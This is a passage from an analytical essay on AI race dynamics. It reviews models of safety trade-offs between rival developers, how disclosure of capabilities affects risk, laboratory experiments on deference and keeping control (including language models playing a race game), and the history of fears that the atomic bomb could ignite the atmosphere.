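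Some actors may value winning so highly that no plausible risk would deter them. If victory is four times as good as a disaster is bad, building alone is worthwhile at any risk of disaster below 80%. A reader of the essay points out that the head of a company might see superintelligence as a way to avoid dying of old age. For a government that mainly fears domination by its rival, a halt it can verify removes that threat. But an actor that wants the benefits of winning would still want to build, so other parties would have to share those benefits with it, threaten it with a large enough penalty, or deny it the means to build.

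## What rivals know about each other's progress

*Racing to Ruin* shows that an agreement to hold back can fail if rivals are slow to detect cheating, so each side needs to see whether the other is keeping its word. Rivals without an agreement may be safer if they know less about who is ahead. This point does not extend to knowledge of how dangerous the technology is.

### Three states of knowledge

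*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out the model that later work on this question builds on. Each of n teams has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's technology works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. This s corresponds to π in Tan's model, except that the team chooses it.

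A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival wins safely gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. Differences in capability usually decide the race when μ is large, but a team can win by cutting corners when μ is small.

If no team knows any capability, including its own, they all choose the same safety level. Lowering it by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more than losing to an equally safe rival. But the team also adds ε to the danger if it wins, which happens one time in n. The gain and the loss balance at

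s = μ/(en).

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses

s = x/(en − e + 1).

Weak teams take more risks because they are unlikely to win otherwise.

If everyone knows everything, only the gap Δ between the best two teams matters, and the leader's safety level is

s = Δ/e.

To overtake the leader, the second team would have to be less safe by Δ. Winning would then be worth s − Δ to it, and losing would be worth (1 − e)s. The leader can take more precautions until these two values are equal, but beyond that point the second team would overtake it. In all three cases, s is 1 if the formula gives a higher number.

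Averaged over all possible capabilities, the formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity and μ | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 3 | 0% | 8% | 16% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the first row, teams that know nothing take full precautions because they cannot tell whether skipping any would make a difference. If teams know only their own capabilities, the danger comes when a weak team wins, which happens only if its rival is weak too. If they know both capabilities, two strong teams can also be dangerous. With capabilities of 1.9 and 1.8, the winner's safety level is 0.95 if the teams know only their own, but 0.1 if they know both.

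Knowing more can also help. If the capabilities are 1.3 and 0.2, the winner's safety level rises from 0.65 to 1 when the teams learn how far apart they are. With enmity at 0.5, this benefit outweighs the harm on average when μ is below about 1.67, as in the last row of the table.

The risk also depends on the number of teams and the enmity between them. With five teams instead of two, the risks in the first row rise to 60%, 67% and 67%. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds a pledge to give away part of the winner's profits, which lowers the effective enmity. If the firms pledged half and valued the donations as highly as their own profits, the 42% risk would fall to 23%. Firms that had learned each other's capabilities would still usually want to join the pledge.

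In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI research was close to the case in which teams know nothing, because developers knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was. That is less true now that companies publish test results for their models, though *Cooperating against Catastrophe* notes that companies often keep the capabilities of their internal models private. AI developers are probably between the second case and the third.

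### When disclosure calms a race

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace this with a probability. In their model of two states, the chance that a state wins is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead)),

where the lead is the difference between the two scores. They call m the "decisiveness" of the race. A lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 77% if it is 6 and 98% if it is 20. As m grows without limit, the model turns into the earlier one.

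Disclosure tells the two states how far apart they are. With enmity at 0.9, their equations give these chances of disaster when both states know the gap:

| Gap in capability | Less decisive race (m = 3) | More decisive race (m = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 54% |
| 1 | 9% | 4% |

States cut corners on safety when they learn that their capabilities are close, and have less reason to when they learn that they are far apart. Both effects are stronger when the race is more decisive, and which is larger on average depends on m. In a simulation with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that disclosing both states' capabilities makes the race safer than keeping them private if m is below 6, and more dangerous if m is above 6.

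Decisiveness matters most in a close race. Two equally capable states that know they are equal each choose a safety level of 2/(me), up to a maximum of 1, so halving m can double their safety. When each state knows only its own capability, much of the danger comes from states that know they are weak, and these states respond less to a change in m. States that do not know even their own capability are never in more danger than states that do.

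Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that races are less decisive early, when nobody knows which approach will work, and more decisive near the end. If so, openness helps at first and does harm later. But they concede that decisiveness is hard to measure, and infer it from how confident scientists and officials sounded. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) make a related objection to the original model. They argue that the harm in that model comes less from knowing who is ahead than from knowing exactly what it takes to win, which nobody yet knows about the most powerful forms of AI.

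The danger is greater if the loser's technology can also cause a disaster, because each state then benefits less from its own precautions. If winner and loser contribute equally to the risk and enmity is at its maximum, states that know nothing about capabilities may choose only half the safety level they otherwise would.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with four historical cases:

- **Far apart, in secret.** In 1957 the Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.
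- **Close together, in public.** The Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States sped up its own programme and launched one four months later.
- **Close together, in secret.** South Africa built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 without setting off a race.
- **Far apart, in public.** Most states without nuclear weapons know that they are far behind, and have accepted a treaty instead of racing.

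The authors chose one case for each combination, so the cases illustrate the model but do not test it. The missile race also fits the model only partly. The United States learned in 1961 that it was well ahead, yet it had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965.

### Learning while waiting

In both of these models, each side makes a single choice, but in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), two states learn as the race goes on. Each state is at one of three levels of knowledge and has a fixed chance of reaching the next in every period. A state can deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. At the third level, it can deploy with no risk. Winning is worth 0, a disaster −1 and losing −e.

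A simplified example shows which side is likely to deploy too early. The leader needs one more discovery to make its technology safe, and the laggard needs two. Each discovery is equally likely to come from either side, so if both wait, the leader wins three times in four. Either side can instead make one early attempt, with an 11% chance of disaster. The leader's attempt would succeed 79% of the time. An attempt that fails without causing disaster changes nothing. If both sides try, the leader goes first. Enmity is 0.3.

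| | Weak laggard | Capable laggard |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the laggard's attempt would succeed | 9% | 49% |
| What happens | Both wait | Both try early |
| Chance of disaster | 0% | 12% |
| Leader's expected payoff | −0.08 | −0.14 |
| Laggard's expected payoff | −0.23 | −0.37 |

The capable laggard tries early because it would probably lose by waiting. The leader would wait if the laggard did too, but when the laggard is about to try, waiting is worth −0.29 to the leader and going first is worth −0.14. The leader therefore goes first, and it causes most of the disasters in the second column.

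A leader can also create the danger on its own. If enmity were above about 0.49, this leader would deploy early even if the laggard were sure to wait. The weak laggard would deploy early against a leader sure to wait only if enmity were above 0.73.

In the full model, Stafford and colleagues find that a laggard deploys early if it is hostile enough and its technology is good enough. In that case, catching up can reduce the risk, because the laggard can use what it has learned to deploy the same capability more safely. A less hostile or less capable laggard waits, and catching up then raises the risk. They prove this only for some values of the model's parameters, but report similar results from calculations over a wider range.

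Stafford and colleagues mention that other countries might respond to a frustrated laggard by helping it catch up or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Both could go wrong, since a laggard too weak to be dangerous becomes more reckless as it starts to catch up. They think reducing enmity may work better, and in their model it never increases the risk.

Being ahead instead of behind is worth 0.15 in the first column of the table and 0.23 in the second, which shows the more dangerous race, although both sides are worse off in that race. A knowledge lead helps everyone else only if the leader can use it to make the technology safe.

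A lead in safety research can also make the saviour premium real instead of imagined. Tan suggests the premium could arise because one side invests more in this research. If one team learns at a rate of 0.7 per year and its rival at 0.4, their safety probabilities after three years are about 0.88 and 0.70. If a disaster causes a loss of 100, the better-informed team's premium is about 18.

### Making a rival safer or faster

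If the leader knows more about safety, it could share that knowledge instead of relying on its lead. Whether the leader gains from sharing depends on how the rival uses the knowledge.

Armstrong and colleagues' model can illustrate the difference. In this example, both capabilities are public, enmity is 0.5, and the leader is 0.2 ahead. We then add a hypothetical technique that halves the chance of disaster at any level of precaution without slowing its user down.

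| Who knows what | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody has the technique | 60% |
| Only the leader has the technique | 20% |
| Both sides have the technique | 40% |
| Both have the technique, and the leader has given away half its lead | 45% |
| Nobody has the technique, and the leader has given away half its lead | 80% |

Knowledge that only makes the rival faster raises the risk from 60% to 80%. A safety technique that both sides have lowers the risk to 40%, not the expected 30%, because both sides relax their other precautions.

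The race is safest when only the leader has the technique and the rival knows this. The rival then has less reason to overtake the leader, because doing so would replace a fairly safe winner with a more dangerous one. If the leader shares the technique, the rival no longer has this reason to hold back.

But the leader always wins in this example, so the rival's own safety never matters. If the rival is certain to deploy, sharing looks much better. A technique that raises the rival's safety probability from 0.8 to 0.9 is worth 10 to a leader who would lose 100 in a disaster. That equals the saviour premium for taking over from the same rival when its safety probability is 0.9, and the leader doesn't have to win a race to get it.

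Stafford and colleagues find that better safety can also tempt states to deploy a technology they had been holding back. In one of their examples, with enmity at 0.3, both states can hold back the most capable version if deploying it carries a risk above about 20%, but both deploy it immediately if the risk is below about 17%. Research that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. A large enough improvement still helps, and so does almost any improvement if the states are already reckless. So safety knowledge is more likely to help when shared between bitter enemies than between mild rivals, who may have been waiting only because the technology was too dangerous.

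In practice, the two kinds of knowledge often come together. Understanding why a system fails may also help a rival build a stronger one, and a warning about a danger can reveal how advanced the sender is. Ding finds that advanced laboratories withhold such warnings more often than others because they have more to lose if a rival speeds up. In one example, 18% of advanced laboratories with evidence of a danger publish it, compared with 28% of the others.

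A confidential channel to the people who can fix the problem would help. In the same example, a rival speeds up after 61% of public warnings without such a channel, but after only 8% with one. If the rival reacted more often than that when the channel existed, advanced laboratories would all report privately, and a public warning would no longer indicate that the sender was ahead.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software. It published the warning and some of the model's test results, but sent details of the unfixed flaws privately. Ding notes that public records cannot show whether the announcement changed the plans of its competitor OpenAI.

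Some safety knowledge is hard to share even when both sides want to, because it consists of experience that nobody has written down. Asia Experts Forum's *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology* quotes a 2024 article on nuclear safety by Ding (not the author of the warnings model). According to the article, scientists need to build trust by working together before they will share such knowledge.

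### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader could also share discoveries on the condition that the laggard stops researching. Under such a deal in *The IAEA Solution*, the leader hands over an older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the laggard makes progress but never gets closer to the leader. The leader has already tested what it hands over, so the laggard avoids repeating the leader's accidents. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

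When there is a lot to gain from winning, the deal may work only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one example, a laggard one discovery behind would rather race. If it is two behind, both sides accept the deal. At three or more, the leader no longer fears the laggard enough to share anything. Lower stakes do not necessarily help, since the leader prefers not to share at any gap when Stafford and Trager reduce the penalty for losing from 4 to 1.

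Paying the laggard to stay out of the race can fail where sharing knowledge works. Under a payment deal, the gap keeps growing until the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it may refuse from the start. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to threaten to rejoin the race. Stafford and Trager also find that some deals survive if the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing research in secret, or if the laggard cannot see what the leader has discovered.

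Their real-world example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. States without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, and in return gained access to civilian nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that they comply and helps them prevent reactor accidents and the theft of nuclear material. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them.

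It is unclear how much of this restraint came from sharing knowledge. Stafford and Trager cite studies finding that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons, though one of those studies also found that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely. Promises of protection from nuclear-armed allies also contributed to the restraint. The states that offered the technology already had the bomb, so the treaty is weak evidence that two rivals would make the same trade while either could still win.

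## Laboratory experiments on racing, deferring and holding authority

Most of the models so far assume that each actor makes the choice that serves it best. In a laboratory, researchers can fix the payoffs, control who knows what, and see whether people behave this way. Experiments have studied how people act in a race, whether they leave a decision to somebody better informed, and whether they keep authority when giving it up would earn them more.

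### Leaving a decision to people who know more

According to the theory of the swing voter's curse, uninformed voters should often abstain, because their votes may cancel those of people who know the answer. In *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory*, Marco Battaglini, Rebecca Morton and Thomas Palfrey tested this with 56 Princeton students.

In each round, a group of seven students had to say which of two jars the experimenter had picked. Both jars held six white balls, but jar 1 also held two red ones and jar 2 two yellow ones. Each student privately drew one ball. A red or yellow ball identified the jar, while a white ball revealed nothing. The students then voted for a jar or abstained. Everyone earned 80 cents if the majority was right and 5 cents if it was wrong, whether or not they had voted. When a student drew a white ball, there was an 82% chance that at least one of the other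 six knew the answer.

In some rounds, a computer also cast two or four votes for jar 1, representing partisans who want that outcome whatever the truth. The theory predicts that uninformed students will then sometimes vote for jar 2, to cancel the computer's votes and let the informed students decide. In half the sessions the jars were equally likely, and in the other half jar 1 had a 56% chance.

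Students who had seen a coloured ball always voted for the right jar. Those who had seen a white ball made these choices:

| Chance of jar 1 | Computer votes for jar 1 | Abstained | Voted for jar 2 | Predicted votes for jar 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 91% | 8% | 0% |
| 50% | 2 | 51% | 43% | 36% |
| 50% | 4 | 19% | 77% | 76% |
| 56% | 0 | 73% | 7% | 0% |
| 56% | 2 | 63% | 30% | 33% |
| 56% | 4 | 38% | 58% | 73% |

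The first row is weak evidence for the theory, since somebody with no idea of the answer might abstain anyway. The last row is much stronger evidence, because most of these students voted for jar 2 even though they had a slight reason to think it was wrong.

When jar 1 was more likely and the computer cast no votes, uninformed students voted for jar 1 about 20% of the time, although according to the theory they should have abstained. Most of these votes came from one of the two sessions, and they became less common with practice.

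Partisans did more damage in larger elections. Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey (2008), in *Information Aggregation and Strategic Abstention in Large Laboratory Elections*, report an efficiency of 100% with no partisans and two equally likely options. With 12 partisan votes for the wrong option, efficiency fell to 50%, while the predicted efficiency was 98%. The 50% figure comes from only five elections.

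Unlike rival developers, the students lost nothing by abstaining, because the whole group earned the same amount. They also knew exactly how well informed they were, because they could not mistake a white ball for a red one. A developer with a poor safety estimate may believe the estimate is good.

### When the expert knows only a little more

In Morton and Tyran (2008), *Let the Experts Decide?*, 141 participants in Copenhagen worked in groups of three to find out whether a prize was in a red or a blue box. Nobody had perfect information, but each participant received a private hint and knew how reliable everyone's hints were. Each member gained 30 points if the group's majority was correct and lost 70 if it was wrong.

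| Reliability of the three hints | Less informed members who abstained | Group is right if all vote | Group is right if the less informed abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 65%, 65% | 92% | 83% | 90% |
| 83%, 79%, 79% | 42% | 90% | 83% |
| 83%, 83%, 79% | 32% | 91% | 83% |

In the first row, the expert knew much more than the others, who were right to abstain. In the other two rows, the less informed members should have voted, because three fairly good opinions together are more reliable than one slightly better opinion, but many still abstained. When all three members had equally reliable hints, only about 6% to 7% of choices were abstentions, so participants seem to have been responding to the presence of an expert.

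Of the 72 people who faced both of the first two situations, half mostly abstained in the first and mostly voted in the second. Another 47% mostly abstained in both. Morton and Tyran suggest that people follow a norm of letting the experts decide, even when it costs them money.

Partial deference can be even worse. If only one of the two less informed members in the second row abstains, the two members who vote may disagree and leave the result to chance, and the group is right 81% of the time.

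These results support leaving a decision to an actor that knows much more about the risk. An actor that knows only slightly more has a weaker claim to sole control, because the group would do better by combining its members' judgments. But the participants could compare the reliability of their hints exactly, whereas developers would first have to agree on who knew more and by how much.

### Racing against a rival

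Participants in the voting experiments all wanted the same result. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) instead had people compete. They recruited participants online to play in pairs, as companies developing a technology.

In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. Choosing Unsafe also earned a player 1.4 more points that round, whatever the rival did. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize.

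The winner then risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment. If players tied, each faced their own risk.

Even the highest maximum setback risk left players a strong incentive to choose Unsafe. A single Unsafe choice is enough to beat a rival that always chooses Safe. In a nine-round race with a maximum of 90%, that choice carries a setback risk of 10% and raises the player's expected payoff from 59 to about 99. But if both players always choose Unsafe, each can expect only about 7. With a maximum of 10%, each can expect 61 if both always choose Unsafe, slightly more than the 59 each can expect if both always choose Safe.

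Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses before collecting the data, and the results supported neither. People chose Unsafe about as often with a maximum of 60% as with a maximum of 90%. Their willingness to take risks, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict how they played. The researchers added the 10% treatment later.

They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 participants. The clearest was that people copied their rivals. If a participant had just chosen Safe in a level race, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high when the rival had just chosen Unsafe. People who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it later.

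The evidence about falling behind is weaker, despite the paper's title. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead was associated with about 26% lower odds of an Unsafe choice. This result is barely statistically significant, and it is no longer significant if the analysis leaves out the participant's first choice. When a participant had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated relationship is slightly reversed, with a lead associated with more Unsafe play. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that none of these patterns proves cause and effect, because each choice depends on everything earlier in the race.

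Every participant had a rival, so the experiment also cannot show how much safer people would have been without one.

A bigger limitation for shared-outcome technologies is that a setback hurt only the winner. The loser kept its earnings however reckless either player had been, so participants who feared a reckless rival could escape the danger by coming second. If a setback had wiped out both players' earnings, people might have raced harder, because coming second would no longer protect them. They might also have held back out of concern for the other player. We cannot tell from the experiment which effect would be larger.

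### Language models as players

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, repeated the race with AI language models in place of people. Fernández Domingos and Han are among the co-authors. The models played under the same rules and the same three levels of risk, and their choices varied widely:

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
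| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

A model can have an average close to the human one and still behave differently. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but more than half of its games fitted none of the common patterns of play that the researchers identified. The rival's previous move was the best predictor of an Unsafe choice for both people and Claude Sonnet 5, while GPT-5-nano responded most to the gap between the players and two of the Gemini models responded most to the level of risk.

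Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last. When the prompt described its company's executive as fond of risk, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). Adding players did not make the language models consistently safer or more reckless, so these races do not settle whether Polborn's model or that of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues is right about extra competitors.

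A model can also give a sensible-looking answer without understanding the game. In the main comprehension test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven compared with people, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time. But it correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time, and calculated expected payoffs correctly 17% of the time.

The model's choices also depended on irrelevant details. The researchers replaced the words "Safe" and "Unsafe" with the letters P and Q and retold the game through different stories. Six of the stories changed the model's behaviour when P meant Safe, but none did when Q meant Safe. Results like these are some evidence of how particular models respond to particular prompts, but poor evidence of how companies or governments would act.

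### Keeping control at a cost

The race offered a prize for winning, so it cannot show whether people also want control for its own sake. *The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2013) examined this with 504 participants, mostly students in Zurich.

Their main game had two players, a principal and an agent, and one of them controlled the choice among 36 cards. One card lay face up and paid each player 10 points. Of the face-down cards, one was best for the principal, another was best for the agent, and the rest paid nothing. Each player could pay for a chance to learn what all the cards were, and a higher chance cost more. The player without control then suggested a card, and the player in control picked one.

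The principal began with control but could hand it to the agent before either of them searched. Handing it over makes the agent search harder, because it can act on what it finds, and lets the principal spend less on searching. The disadvantage is that an informed agent will pick its own favourite card.

How much this matters depends on what the agent's favourite card pays the principal, whose own favourite pays 40. If the agent's card pays the principal only 20, a principal who wants to earn as much as possible should keep control. Principals did so about 85% of the time. If the agent's card pays 35, the principal should always hand over control, but few did:

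| What the principal's favourite card pays the agent | Principals who handed over control | Principal's earnings after handing over | Principal's earnings after keeping control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 35.5% | 24.9 | 19.1 |
| 20 | 42.7% | 26.6 | 18.4 |

Principals who kept control earned 23% less than those who gave it up in the first treatment and 31% less in the second. Because principals chose whether to keep control, the two groups may also have differed in other ways. To allow for this, Fehr and colleagues calculated what the principals who kept control could have expected to earn, given their own beliefs about how hard the agent would search. By this measure, handing over control would have paid better in 68% of cases in the first treatment and 92% in the second.

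Practice helped only partly. In a longer version with 50 rounds and a larger benefit from handing over control, principals handed it over 56.5% of the time in the last 25 rounds.

Fehr and colleagues think one reason principals keep control is that they dislike being overruled. Some principals who had handed over control learned which card they would have preferred, then saw the agent choose another. Others received the same payoff from the agent's choice but didn't learn which card they would have preferred. The overruled principals were less likely than the others to hand over control in the next round.

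Players with control also put more effort into searching than the theory predicts, and players without it put in less. Between 30% and 50% of those without control did not search at all, although a small effort cost almost nothing. An actor that takes control may therefore lose information that others would have gathered if they had kept a say.

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, separated the practical benefit of deciding from the value people place on deciding for its own sake. Most participants valued the right to decide beyond what it could earn them.

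If leaders of companies or governments feel the same way, they gain something from control that depends on neither the prize nor the danger. This could change a close decision, but it would matter less when the difference in safety is large. In the earlier example, an actor loses 14 by taking over from a safer rival. To gain from taking over, it would have to value control itself at more than 14, when the whole prize is worth only 10.

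The principals in Zurich already had control and only had to decide whether to keep it. People who refuse to give up authority might still be unwilling to fight someone for it. The principals also decided alone, whereas companies and governments usually make such decisions in groups.

### Setting one outcome for everybody

*Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty* (Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues, 2020) describes a laboratory game based on the free-driver problem, in which whoever wants the most cooling decides for everybody. Participants produced more cooling than was best for the group, and the group lost money as a result.

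Letting participants reverse one another's cooling then led to heavy losses and very unequal earnings. Some of the losses followed from the game's incentives, and others from participants departing from the choices that theory predicts. Groups of several players did even worse than pairs with this option available.

These losses fit the model by Heyen and colleagues. They are also a reason to be careful about relying on the threat of such a clash to make countries bargain, especially when many are involved.

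In *The human factor limits hope of climate fixes*, an article from the European economics and environment institute EIEE, one of the researchers compares such experiments to testing a new aeroplane in a wind tunnel. They can reveal flaws in a set of rules before anyone relies on it. The comparison works best when the laboratory reproduces the feature that matters. This game reproduced a shared temperature, but its players disagreed about the goal, not about a risk.

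### An experiment that would combine these features

People deferred to the better informed most readily when everyone wanted the same thing and nobody lost anything by deferring. Uninformed students in Princeton abstained 91% of the time when the jars were equally likely and there were no partisans. In Zurich, where the two players preferred different cards, principals handed over control only about 40% of the time even when doing so would have earned them more. The experiments also differ in many other ways, so the gap cannot be attributed to conflicting interests alone.

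Whether competition stops people from deferring is still unknown, because none of these experiments combines the necessary features:

| Experiment | Do players share the bad outcome? | Do some know more about the risk or the right choice? | Do they compete for control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* | Yes | Yes | No |
| Morton and Tyran | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fernández Domingos and Han | No | No | They compete for a prize |
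| Fehr and colleagues | Partly | Only after searching | No, one player starts with it |
| Abatayo and colleagues | Yes | No, they want different things | Yes, each can change the outcome |

A simple experiment could give two players 20 euros each and let either deploy a technology that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If it is safe, the player who deploys it gains 10 euros and the other gains 4. If it is unsafe, both lose their 20 euros. One player has a private test that is right 60% of the time, and the other has an independent test that is right 90% of the time.

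Suppose the less informed player's test says that the technology is safe. Deploying at once is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20, or −2. The value of waiting depends on what the rival will do and on who bears the loss:

| What the rival does | Waiting, if both players bear the loss | Waiting, if only the player who deploys bears it | Deploying first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploys only if its own test says the technology is safe | 1.36 | 2.16 | −2 |
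| Always deploys | −5.6 | 2.4 | −2 |

A player who cares only about money should let a careful rival go first. They should go ahead of a reckless rival if both players would bear the loss, but not if it would fall only on whoever went first. An experiment with a private setback therefore cannot substitute for one with a shared disaster.

Researchers could first tell the less informed player that the rival is a computer that always follows its test. Anyone who still deployed first would be giving up money, perhaps because they wanted control or trusted their own test too much. Replacing the computer with another person would show whether competition makes this choice more common. A further treatment could let players judge for themselves how reliable their tests were, to show whether people who overrate their own knowledge are the ones who take control.

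## The atomic bomb and Soviet biological weapons

Two historical cases let us compare what people expected from controlling a technology with what they got. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and the Soviet Union kept a large biological weapons programme after promising to give such weapons up.

The atomic bomb is an imperfect example of a shared-outcome technology. The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki harmed the people there and left the country that dropped them unhurt. But before the first test, some physicists feared an accident that would have killed everyone.

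### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, Robert Oppenheimer led a group of physicists in Berkeley studying possible bombs. One of them, Edward Teller, wanted to use the heat of a fission bomb, which splits heavy atoms, to make light atoms fuse and release far more energy. Teller noticed that the same heat might fuse nitrogen in the air or hydrogen in the sea. If each reaction triggered others, the fire could spread around the world. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) points out that a single test could have done this before the public knew the project existed.

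Oppenheimer took the problem to Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory and was on holiday at a lake in Michigan. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* dates this visit to July 1943, but Ord places the episode in 1942. According to Nautilus, the two men decided to continue the project while having the risk calculated, because Germany might be building a bomb.

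Hans Bethe, an expert on fusion, had already started work on the problem. In a 1991 interview reprinted in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023), he recalls finding the reaction "incredibly unlikely". Teller soon agreed, as did Oppenheimer after returning from Michigan. Emil Konopinski and others later made better calculations. Bethe believed that Compton never saw any of this work, so one of the two men who decided to go ahead may not have known why it was safe.

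General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, also knew about the idea. Shortly before the first test in July 1945, Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether it would destroy the world. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) reports that this annoyed Groves, who later decided the joke had calmed people's nerves.

Nobody outside the project could check the calculations, and no other country had a say in whether to accept the risk. Ord argues that a single nation, let alone a handful of scientists, had no right to decide this for humanity. The scientists also wanted the bomb to work, which could have biased them. Ord suggests that the project could have stayed secret while appointing one group to make the strongest case against a test and another to repeat the analysis independently.

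Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a Los Alamos report in 1946, a year after the test. They compared the energy fusing nitrogen would release with the energy the hot air would lose as radiation. Where they were unsure, they exaggerated the danger, for example by assuming that nitrogen nuclei would fuse whenever they collided hard enough.

The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. In a comment that Horgan reprints, the historian Alex Wellerstein notes that the margin was smallest at tens of billions of degrees, where the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. No bomb they were considering could have heated enough air to that temperature. The report recommended further work anyway, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

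Gregory Breit's group repeated the analysis in 1951 at Teller's request and reached essentially the same conclusion. In the 1970s, scientists at the Livermore laboratory calculated that a bomb could ignite the ocean only if the water had 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and the bomb were about four million times as powerful as the largest ever exploded.

The scientists were right, but Ord doubts they had checked carefully enough to be sure. In 1954, Los Alamos expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release as much energy as 5 million tons of TNT. It released three times as much, because the designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. An error that large in the fusion rate would have wiped out the margin of 1.6. But reaching the dangerous temperature would still have taken an enormous amount of energy, so the case for safety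 did not depend on that margin alone.

German leaders had heard of a similar danger. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, wrote that Werner Heisenberg could not say for certain whether a chain reaction would stop. Both sides would have gained from knowing the answer, since an ignited atmosphere would have killed them all. But the Americans could not have shared their calculations with the Germans without revealing that they were working on a bomb.

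### Where "three in a million" came from

In a popular version of this story, the Americans went ahead because the chance of disaster was below three in a million. The figure comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck in *The American Weekly*. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage. Buck, paraphrasing Compton rather than quoting him, writes that he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth had been more than about three in one million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower.

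The radiation physicist Horace Dudley repeated the figure in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1975. Bethe replied that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities" but "simply impossible". He had sounded less certain just after the war. According to *Time*, he told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", and Bethe (1946) called the public's concern "very well taken" before examining the physics.

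In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the physicist Adrian Kent tried to find out where the number came from. He found no probability in the Los Alamos report and no way to calculate one from it. The margin of 1.6 is a ratio of energies and does not measure the chance of a disaster. In 2000, Kent asked Bethe about the probability figure through an intermediary. Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and said it was far too large.

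Kent thinks Compton probably did give Buck the number, because Compton never corrected the article. Philip Ball, who wrote the Nautilus article, is more sceptical. Many of the quotations in Buck's article match Compton's 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, almost word for word, so Ball wonders how much of the interview took place. The memoir gives no number and sets a stricter condition, that nobody should make the bomb without a firm conclusion that it could not ignite the air or the sea. The number has also changed in retelling. Horgan gives it as one in three million, which is a ninth of the figure in Buck's article.

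The only evidence for the threshold is therefore one second-hand account from 14 years after the test, and there is no sign that the threshold came from a calculation. It would also have been less cautious than it sounds. Kent judges such risks by multiplying the probability by the number of people who would die. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of three in a million amounts to an expected loss of about 7,000 lives, without counting future generations.

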